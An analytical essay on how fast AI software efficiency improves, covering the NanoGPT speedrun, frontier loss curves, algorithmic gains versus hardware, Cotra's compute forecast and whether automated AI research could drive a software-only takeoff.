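The NanoGPT speedrun is the closest thing to a record of software progress on fixed hardware. Participants train a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text. The starting point was a copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set by 36 contributors up to March 2026, by which point training time had fallen from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The Decoder reported a 33-fold speedup over 82 steps, which corresponds to a training time of about 1.36 minutes.

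A 31-fold gain in 22 months is a halving every four and a half months, much faster than any of the estimates for the field as a whole. But the contestants started well behind the state of the art, and much of their progress consisted of catching up:

| Source of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from earlier work | 3.0 times |
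| Invented during the speedrun | 1.6 times |

Most of the gain came from fairly simple steps. One record came from adopting a newly released library for the Transformer's attention calculations, which cut the time substantially, and another came from upgrading to a newer version of the programming framework. Contestants' own inventions accounted for a 1.6-fold gain over 22 months, or about 29 per cent a year. A third of the later records contain such an invention, compared with one of the first twenty.

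Two estimates cover a longer period, starting with the training of the original GPT-2 in 2019. According to METR, Whitfill put the total speedup on fixed hardware at 707 times, while Hans Gundlach put the reduction in cost at about 75 times. They agree that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 30 times over seven years. Most of the rest of Whitfill's figure would have to come from getting more operations per second out of the same chips, for example by storing numbers less precisely, and such gains depend on what the chip supports.

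Nobody knows how many of the tricks would help a large model. The best evidence that some do is Muon, an optimiser that one contestant introduced in the third record. The Chinese developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later used it to train models thousands of times larger. METR cautions that what matters at 124 million parameters is probably very different from what matters above 100 billion. Because contestants train only small models, they have no reason to reject tricks that fail at larger scales and would never discover tricks that work only there.

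The hardware is fixed only for the final run. Contestants can make as many trial runs as they can pay for, and the list of records doesn't include the failures. Progress might have been slower with a limit on trial runs. So the speedrun shows that software can improve a great deal without a larger training run, but it doesn't show that software can improve that much without more compute for experiments.

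AI agents have also set records. Between late 2025 and early 2026, four entries credited both an AI system and a human. One of these systems, Station, found that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months, which the human contestants had missed. METR rated all four contributions as shallow to moderate, but saw little difference between them and recent human entries. The teams did not say how much compute the agents had used or how many attempts had failed. Agents have become much more capable since then.

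### The acceleration of 2026

Records of small models are weak evidence of what the leading developers can do, and until recently those developers kept their figures secret. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models on a sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced important results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the recent model.

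Nearly all of the improvement in loss since GPT-4 came after GPT-5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the two models had similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart. The loss then began to fall about seven times as fast as before.

If loss on OpenAI's code falls by 11 per cent for every tenfold increase in compute, as Kaplan and colleagues found for web text, reducing it from 0.90 to 0.76 with unchanged methods would take roughly 30 times as much compute. OpenAI could have achieved this reduction with 30 times as much hardware, with methods and data that were 30 times as efficient, or with a combination, such as 6 times as much hardware and 5 times the efficiency.

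Cotra, Denain and Cunningham could measure the change in slope from OpenAI's figures, but those figures do not show what caused it. OpenAI did not give each model's training compute or describe its data and methods, so nobody outside the company can divide the gain between compute, data and algorithms. Ho and colleagues' estimates have the same problem, but OpenAI's figures leave out compute altogether. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, without separating the two. gw's explanation, that a two-year backlog of research was applied at once, fits the same curve. OpenAI also reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

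The curve may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz says the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it. He also mentions that the sample of code is small. In addition, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so a better model can have the same loss per token. That might hide some progress in 2024, but it would not explain a rapid fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

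Pretraining loss also leaves out a large part of software progress. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI and stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

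| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. They were far more capable than GPT-4o with practically the same loss, and more capable than GPT-4.5, which had a lower one. On the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the step from GPT-4o to o1 was about half a unit, or almost a year of normal progress. The flat part of OpenAI's curve was therefore a pause in one kind of progress while another was moving fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and traced it to reasoning models. Some of that gain also required more compute, since reasoning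 models do additional training and produce much longer answers.

Outsiders have tried hardest to separate the causes behind Anthropic's record. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the company's recent acceleration. It thought that a hiring spree, new data or a single research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of them could explain why it lasted. Its best guess was that about 80 per cent of the speedup came from Anthropic's use of its own AI for research, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. Kaplan's article offers a little public support for ruling out compute, since IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

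## How sharply new software can cut the hardware needed

Most measured software gains lie between a factor of ten and a few thousand, and took years to build up. Steiner agreed that software adapts to hardware, but he had in mind a change of more than 20 orders of magnitude in the hardware needed for human-level AI. He also thought that advances in software could be much harder to predict than those in hardware.

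### What a cut of 20 orders of magnitude would mean

A swap test can only measure programs that people have already written, and people mostly write programs for the computers they have. They have seldom looked for the smallest machine that could do the job. So the long history of adapting software to the computers available doesn't rule out a method that needs far less hardware.

A huge saving can even look like adaptation in a swap test. Suppose an old algorithm tries every combination of n yes-or-no choices, which takes 2ⁿ steps, and a new one solves the same problem in n³ steps:

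| Size of problem (n) | Old algorithm | New algorithm | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 | almost none |
| 20 | 1 million | 8,000 | 130 times |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ | 125,000 | 9 billion times |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 1 million | 10²⁴ times |

On a computer limited to 1,000 steps, the new algorithm is useless, and anyone who tested it there would conclude that it needs a big machine. On a computer that can run a million steps, it solves problems of size 100, for which the old algorithm would need 10³⁰ steps. Shulman's remark and Steiner's claim can therefore both be true of the same algorithm. The saving depends on how far the goal is beyond what the old method could do, and nobody knows how far human-level AI is beyond what current methods can do.

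How far new software could cut compute also depends on how much the current method needs. The largest training runs use somewhat more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Cutting that by 20 orders of magnitude would leave about a million operations, barely enough to count the letters in a couple of novels. Steiner's number makes sense only if the best current method would need far more compute than anyone has, perhaps 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

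Yudkowsky describes a drop of roughly this size in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He suggests that, with the knowledge of 1960, the least computation-intensive way to get human-level AI from an unlimited computer might have been to rerun evolution as a tournament between programs, which would take 10⁴³ operations. Training a brain-sized network with modern methods, as Cotra imagined it, would take about ten orders of magnitude fewer. The bottom of the scale is the computation of a single brain over 32 years, which is 10²⁴ operations by Cotra's figures. Yudkowsky thinks both ends of this scale are bad guides, and offers it only to show people who rely on such estimates that the requirement keeps falling. As a limit, he prefers to imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995, which could perform about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations in a month.

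But the first ten orders of magnitude of that drop saved no actual hardware, because nobody could have run 10³³ operations either. A hardware overhang depends on how far the first feasible method's requirement falls below the compute that people already own. If the requirement falls in small steps, someone can build human-level AI as soon as it reaches the capacity of the largest computer. A single giant step could take it far below that capacity. The size of the individual steps therefore matters more than the total drop.

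### Yudkowsky's backtest

Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that if this had been true in the past, old methods could match newer results with modestly more compute. Techniques from before 2017 would match GPT-2, a 2019 model, with about twice its compute. Techniques from 2006 would reach professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute, and would reproduce anything deep learning had achieved by 2021 with about 50 times the compute originally used.

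The GPT-2 prediction is the easiest to check, because the Transformer dates from 2017 and Gundlach and colleagues measured its advantage over the LSTM. Their curves give a factor of 14 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and, extrapolated a long way, roughly 600 at 10²¹ FLOP, about the scale of GPT-2. If the compute needed halved every two and a half years, a 600-fold gain would take 23 years. Yudkowsky was right that a factor of 2 is much too low. But the gain depended on the amount of compute, as Shulman's side would predict, so someone with a small computer would have gained much less.

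Nobody seems to have tried the experiment with 2006 techniques, but Yudkowsky gives a suggestive example. In the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films, the winning entry of 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models from about half a dozen families. A contestant today might train one large model instead. But according to Yudkowsky, wider networks didn't help much at the time and deeper ones didn't work, so there was no standard way to turn a lot more compute into better results. With fifty times the compute, the team would probably have just averaged more models. This counts heavily against the idea that extra compute can smoothly substitute for newer methods, and it fits Xu's model, in which old methods stall.

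The backtest is a little unfair to Cotra, who did not expect all progress to be smooth. In a passage reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, she distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs that reduce the compute needed for a transformative model from an impossible amount to a feasible one. Her halving rate describes only the steady improvement. She started from Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months and the 13 to 36 months that Christiano drew from Grace's survey. She chose a slower rate, partly because researchers can work directly on a benchmark but nobody can yet work directly on reducing the compute a transformative model needs.

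Astral Codex Ten considers that rate, about 30 per cent a year, the main reason her forecast came out too late, since Epoch AI later estimated 200 per cent. Part of the higher figure may come from growing compute instead of better ideas. Even if it all comes from better ideas, software that improves threefold every year would take 42 years to gain 20 orders of magnitude. A faster steady rate counts against Cotra's forecast, but it isn't the kind of change Steiner described.

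### How unevenly algorithms improve

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson used textbooks and research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for the same problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while about 14 per cent had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent of the families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

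Rates of improvement vary so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one problem, and very large savings are uncommon but not extraordinary. This supports Steiner's argument. However, Sherry and Thompson compared the number of steps that algorithms need in theory, and they studied textbook problems, which have exact statements that don't change. An AI system consists of many algorithms working together. If one of them uses 90 per cent of the compute, eliminating that part entirely reduces the total only tenfold. Cutting the total by 20 orders of magnitude would require replacing nearly all of the algorithms at once.

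Christiano knew of very few huge breakthroughs on problems people already cared about. Byrnes, who expects a breakthrough in AI, concedes in *Foom and doom 1* (2025) that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, a baseball bat with a new shape, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Most of these came from areas very unlike a crowded research field with billions of dollars in funding.

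AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden gains in the rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list at the end of each year, measuring them in years of progress at the usual rate. It found no jump worth ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The one jump it considered notable, in 2008, was worth four years. A new version of Rybka took the lead that year, but the Swedish testers had also begun to replace 1.2 GHz computers with 2.4 GHz ones that had eight times the memory, so software explains only part of the gain.

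Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and 13 found that software gained a factor of 32 in eight years while hardware gained a factor of 8. At that pace, a ten-year jump, counting progress in both, would be worth about 1,000 times as much compute. By this rough conversion, the chess record rules out single jumps of more than about a factor of 1,000, but not jumps of 10 or even 100. It provides little evidence about the first workable method in a field, because chess programs could already play whole games by 1984.

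### Go networks and reasoning models

The Go program KataGo looks like an example of a very sharp cut in the hardware needed, because it plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core. The commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* who gave this example said KataGo ranks 5 dan on the Online Go Server when it evaluates a single position per move, but cited no matches showing that older programs can't reach that level on large clusters.

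If the comparison is right, the program needs enormously less hardware to run, but training it still took a lot of modern hardware. KataGo does most of its computation during training, so anyone who has the finished network needs very little hardware per game. The commenter also pointed out that the search method and the theory behind it are fairly old, and gave most of the credit to the hardware that made neural networks practical.

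Reasoning models instead shift computation from training to use. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that training a language model to reason before it answers improves it about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At Cotra's rate, a tenfold gain would take about eight years. But reasoning models write much longer answers, so each use offsets some of the compute that developers save in training.

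People who followed the dispute over Cotra's forecast disagree about how much this matters. According to *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, reasoning is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier GPT model had taken about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up. A reader replied that the change had given developers about two years of progress almost for free but couldn't continue for long. The reader argued that extra thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, and that reinforcement learning is at least 1,000 times less efficient than pretraining. Astral Codex Ten describes a kink in the trend but no new paradigm of the sort Yudkowsky predicted.

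The reader's figure of two years is about right for a tenfold gain. Astral Codex Ten estimates that training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, so developers would need 1.8 years to get the same benefit from hardware. That is a valuable jump, and a forecast based only on smooth progress will miss it, but it is still only one of Steiner's 20 orders of magnitude.

Yudkowsky's example of a technique that might upset Cotra's numbers was mixture of experts. He chose it in 2021 partly because he expected it to go nowhere and didn't want to draw attention to anything promising. It has since produced gains of roughly 7 to 20 times in experiments at larger scales, again about one order of magnitude.

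### The brain as evidence of a cheaper method

Byrnes argues that a method that needs much less compute must exist because the human brain uses one. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. In his view, the cortex runs a single learning algorithm that starts out nearly random and learns language, vision and everything else from experience. The genome is too small to contain a separate design for each skill. Humans also invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for, with a brain design that has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that developers make up for this with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

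Byrnes's estimate of the hardware is correspondingly low. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming chip of January 2023 could run a human-level AI, after a few years of work to make the program efficient. By 2025 he guessed that one such chip could also train it, using a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. The large models of that year took roughly 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, so a thousandth would be about 10²⁰ to 10²¹. A gaming chip that performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second would need between two weeks and five months to do that much computation.

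The brain is proof of only part of the saving Byrnes estimates. He treats 10¹⁴ operations per second as a very conservative upper limit on what is needed to match it. At that speed a brain performs 10²³ operations in 32 years, and at Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ it performs 10²⁴. These totals are two to three orders of magnitude below training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a saving of that size is possible. The rest of Byrnes's estimate depends on his opinion that the brain does much less useful calculation than these figures suggest.

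Yudkowsky argues that a computer could need less computation than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times per second, so anything a person does in an instant can take at most about 100 steps in a row, and the brain compensates by doing an immense number of things in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another. It can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces in turn, but slow parts working in parallel can't always imitate a long chain of steps, however many there are. Chips also calculate exactly, whereas synapses are noisy. He adds that the brain uses half a million times more energy than physics requires, but that is weaker evidence, because a brain could waste energy on every operation without performing unnecessary ones.

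A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that gaming chips reach their rated speed only when multiplying dense tables of numbers. Most of the brain's connections are idle at any moment, and a program that worked this way would spend much of its time fetching scattered numbers from memory. If so, the brain's algorithm might be a new algorithm that runs poorly on existing hardware.

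The most detailed criticism of *Foom and doom 1* comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who doubts that the first version of a brain-like method would come close to the brain's efficiency. It might, for example, need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, and researchers would then take a good while to close the gap. If a lifetime is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the first version would need 3 × 10²⁶, about as much as the largest training runs use now, so the new method would arrive with little or no overhang. Greenblatt expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superhuman AI on a gaming chip. He also doubts that a simple idea must be quick to perfect. He says one could explain modern language models in 30 pages, but they took many years of research.

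Byrnes agrees that early versions will be worse. He thinks hardly anyone will notice them, because language models will already do everything those versions can. By the time a brain-like system impresses people, he expects it to be nearly finished. He guesses that getting from there to far beyond human ability would take at most 30 person-years of research. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared, and researchers who copy only some of them should get something useful too. A third replied that inventors improved the steam engine gradually, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place.

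Other readers of *Foom and doom 1* questioned whether a better algorithm exists. Several recent alternatives to the Transformer, among them Mamba and the modernised LSTM, match it without clearly beating it. One reader inferred that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. But they all learn to predict text in much the same way, so the bottleneck may lie in that approach, as another reader pointed out. These designs show that rearranging the network has brought little since 2017, but they are much weaker evidence about learning methods that nobody has tried at scale.

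The cost of experiments may help explain why nobody has found Byrnes's algorithm, even if it would run on cheap hardware. A reader estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the computation in a human lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Until recently, few researchers could afford even one experiment of that size, which is a reason to expect more discoveries soon. Cheaper hardware would then have helped bring about the breakthrough, as gwern argued in defence of Moravec.

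Byrnes answered that some ideas are just hard to find. He pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that was still open when he wrote in 2025, after more than 160 years and despite a million-dollar prize. But he also predicted that language models would remain research aids in the same class as search engines, and that prediction looks poor now that METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance with research. If a method that needs much less hardware exists, AI systems may well play a large part in finding it.

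### Where a new method would start

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that a new method would probably change the trend less than Byrnes thinks. He writes that in the past, new paradigms let progress continue after more compute stopped improving results under the old one. He argues that the leading companies have no reason to commit to anything else while language models keep improving. If the models stall, the companies will spend a few months trying the alternatives they already know about, and progress will resume from the same level at about the same rate.

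This is close to Xu's model, and the two crossing curves in the earlier example illustrate its assumption. The new method saves nothing where the curves cross, and its advantage grows gradually from there. Alexander's forecast works if researchers switch near that point. The switch to Transformers fits this pattern less well, because the new design already saved a good deal of compute at the scale of the time.

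He estimates when a new paradigm might arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *x*) chance of lasting another *x* years. Transformers have led the field for nine years, so they have a 9/12 chance of lasting three more, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that something equally important appears within that time. For a change as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25 per cent chance within about five years. The rule uses no information about AI except these dates, so it is mainly useful as an argument against people who are sure that a new paradigm is decades away.

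Alexander expects a smooth handover, which is hard to reconcile with another point he makes. The Transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they wouldn't have to do so again. A company that found a better method in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train a network the size of a human brain. Progress might stay on its earlier trend if the method needed that much compute, but if it needed only as much as a human brain uses in a lifetime, the company's existing machines could train hundreds of such systems in the time it takes to train one of today's largest models.

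## What the evidence implies for takeoff

Christiano's chess comparison gives some idea of how much a software-only acceleration could achieve. A project in 1995 with chess software from twenty years later could have matched the leading project using about one-fiftieth of the compute.

### Is a factor of 50 a large overhang?

The 50-fold gain from chess research is small by the standards of today's AI industry. Astral Codex Ten cites 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute, which gives developers a factor of 50 in about three years. The chess gain took twenty years, an average of 22 per cent a year. If AI systems had done the same research ten times as fast, the gain would have averaged about sevenfold a year, which is still less than the 10.7-fold a year that Epoch AI estimates for current AI progress from hardware and software together.

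The same factor looks much larger if the project uses its software to play better instead of to save money. According to Hippke's table, Stockfish 8 on a 1995 Pentium, at three minutes per move, would have had a rating of about 3200. That is 350 points above Kasparov, whose level the best PC programs would not reach for another decade. Extra compute still improved play a great deal at that stage, so software equivalent to 50 times more compute added hundreds of points.

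Extra compute helps language models too. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 2.7 times as much training compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. A factor of 50 would add about 25 points, more than the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At a rate of 10.7-fold a year, a factor of 50 equals about 20 months of progress arriving at once. The comparison is loose, because Christiano measured the compute for running a program and these figures concern training. But it suggests that an overhang as large as the one in chess would cause a serious jump in capability, but one well short of a whole takeoff.

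### Two conclusions from the same measurements

AI software has improved much faster than chess software, so a forecast for AI should start from AI's own record. But developers' hardware was growing the whole time. Forethought estimates that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, software efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7.

The distance that AI has to cover shows how much this matters. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured it in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, though anything from 10 to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. Without any speed-up from AI doing research, a factor of 10,000 would take this long:

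| Source of progress | Growth per year | Years for a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software at Epoch AI's rates | 10.7 times | 4 |
| Software alone at Epoch AI's rate | 3.0 times | 8 |
| Software alone, doubling every 13 months | 1.9 times | 14 |

If the last row is right, AI systems would have to make software research almost four times as fast just to compensate for hardware that had stopped growing. Progress would accelerate only if they sped up research even more. The first conclusion is that past progress at fixed compute was slower than people believed, and future progress probably will be too.

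However, the 13-month figure is for compute fixed at about a hundred-millionth of what the largest training runs use today. Gundlach and colleagues' gain of 3,360 times by 2023 depends on having about 10²² FLOP. Someone who already had that much compute in 2012 could have made nearly the whole gain without buying another chip, provided that researchers found the same methods. Slow progress on a small, fixed amount of compute is therefore weak evidence of slow progress on a large, fixed amount.

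It is harder to know whether researchers limited to old hardware would have found the same methods. If every method helped equally at all scales, a bigger computer would let researchers run more tests but would not change which methods there were to find. Forethought contrasts this with a world where each level of compute has its own pool of useful methods. In that world, more compute opens new pools, and researchers gradually exhaust each one. Larger computers also make good ideas easier to recognise, because a method whose advantage grows with compute will eventually beat even a carefully tuned rival.

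If the methods available at 10²⁷ FLOP are largely different from those at 10¹⁸, we can infer little from the smaller scale about how many useful methods exist at the larger one. Forethought imagines compute growing to 10³² FLOP before AI takes over the research. The AI systems might then find many methods that nobody could have used before, which would make a software-only acceleration more likely. Two analogies make this somewhat more plausible. The human brain is largely an enlarged primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can. There is also probably more to gain from organising 10,000 people well than from organising ten.

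The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different situations. A company that has used the same amount of compute for ten years has probably found most of what works at that scale, while one whose compute has just grown a hundredfold has not had time to look. Leading developers today are closer to the latter position. However, a measurement supports the first conclusion, and only analogies support the second. The second is a good reason to widen the range of forecasts in both directions, but a much weaker reason to expect faster progress, since there could also be less to find at the new scale than there was at the old one.

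### Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

A software-only acceleration also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) summarise this as r, the return to research effort. If research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same hardware can run. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

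Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If we average the underlying parameters, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be ten times as fast as at the start. But in two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval extends well below 1.

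The estimates also come from years in which hardware was growing quickly, and Chan and colleagues warn that scale-dependent improvements would bias them upwards. As a rough correction, if the same growth in research effort produced a doubling every 13 months at fixed compute instead of every 7, r would fall by nearly half, from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 to a range of 0.65 to 1.02. Nearly all of the new range is below the threshold of 1. The correction uses numbers from language models at one small scale, so it can't establish that r is below 1, but it does show that the case for r above 1 depends on how much of past software progress needed growing hardware.

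The true value of r may also be higher than the estimates, because most of them leave out improvements made after pretraining and treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues point out that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that, for the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive after a rise of about 16 points on the index, which comes to 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 per cent is too high, because people tend to overestimate such effects, but they also think the effect per point is growing.

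The 15 per cent requirement is based on algorithms improving threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues take lower rates from Gundlach's experiments, 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Those rates would raise the requirement to about 18 per cent and 42 per cent respectively. The recent evidence of acceleration, including the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, can't show whether the loop has passed such a threshold, because nobody held the hardware fixed.

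### Does research need compute for experiments?

The calculation so far counts only the thinking part of research. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes compute even if the final training run never gets larger.

In Davidson's model of takeoff, AI gradually takes over the tasks that make up software research, but experiments still need physical compute. A shortage of one input limits the value of the others. For example, if AI automates half the tasks in a field, output at least doubles, because people can concentrate on the other half. With unlimited AI labour, output rises at most about eightfold, because the remaining half still limits it. Davidson based the strength of this limit on evidence that he calls only weakly relevant.

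His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them, with an 80 per cent range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. He thought it would then take less than a year to reach AI far better than people at nearly everything, because AI would increase software research more than tenfold. Hardware keeps growing in this model, so the three-year estimate is not a forecast for fixed hardware. The model also assumes that better software multiplies the value of compute equally at every scale, which rules out software adaptation.

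Two years later, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research. Their key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ. It describes how far companies shift from one input to the other when their relative prices change. Above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and below 1 it can't. The following table applies their formula to a laboratory with fixed compute, assuming that labour and compute start out equally important:

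| σ | Research output with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | 3,200 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As the price of compute fell relative to wages, the companies used much more compute per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which means AI researchers could largely make up for a lack of hardware. They then assumed that the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and σ came out at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the case shown in the last row of the table.

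The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess many of the wages and chip types. They also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they admit it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 suggest a very different ratio, with about 90 per cent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

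The two versions differ on how large a useful experiment has to be. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some direct evidence on this. It lists 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no calculation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips to test.

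The Transformer is one of the cheap ones. Barnett puts all the training runs in the original paper at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed could repeat in 11 hours. So the most valuable scale-dependent improvement on record did not need a large experiment by today's standards. It was a large one by the standards of 2017, however, and the compute behind new innovations has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the typical innovation in 2028 to need 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at full speed all year could support this many projects:

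| Compute per project (FLOP) | Example | Projects per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹⁹ | The Transformer paper | 79 million |
| 10²⁴ | Barnett's projection for 2028 | 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ | Roughly the largest training runs | 32 |

In the first row, a shortage of compute would hardly matter. In the last, a million brilliant AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute. Barnett's figures may understate the compute that research needs, since they leave out failed experiments and most later checks that a method still helps in large models. They also count a minor adjustment and the Transformer as one innovation each. But the figures could also overstate the compute needed, because researchers used what they had and might have managed with less.

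Small experiments are less reliable when improvements depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important method may show little benefit in a small test, or even do harm, so limits on compute would stop people from finding it as well as from using it. Testing at several small sizes and extrapolating is a partial remedy, which Tian and colleagues used successfully with mixtures of experts. AI systems that do research may become better than people at such predictions, which could ease the compute bottleneck, though someone would still have to check a prediction at full size now and then.

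Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed and ask for more data, most of which only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How Cotra's forecast fared

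Cotra's 2020 report remains the best-known attempt to forecast AI from compute. In a 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared it with six years of data. Cotra had correctly expected AI to keep improving as developers used more compute, when many of her critics did not, and her forecasts of the growth in spending and the fall in the price of compute were both close. Alexander found that her disputed biological anchors mattered little, because the result barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a system like the human brain that learns from tasks lasting hours to days.

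Cotra's main error was to assume that software would improve by 30 per cent a year, which Epoch AI later estimated at 200 per cent. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 10.7-fold. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander likes this result because it matches what people in the field now expect, but that is a weaker test than matching what happened.

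Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the forecast. She relied mostly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study. Alexander attributes the error to AlexNet's task having become easy, with little left to improve, while the frontier had much more room for improvement. Gains that grow with compute would produce the same pattern, because frontier models kept getting larger.

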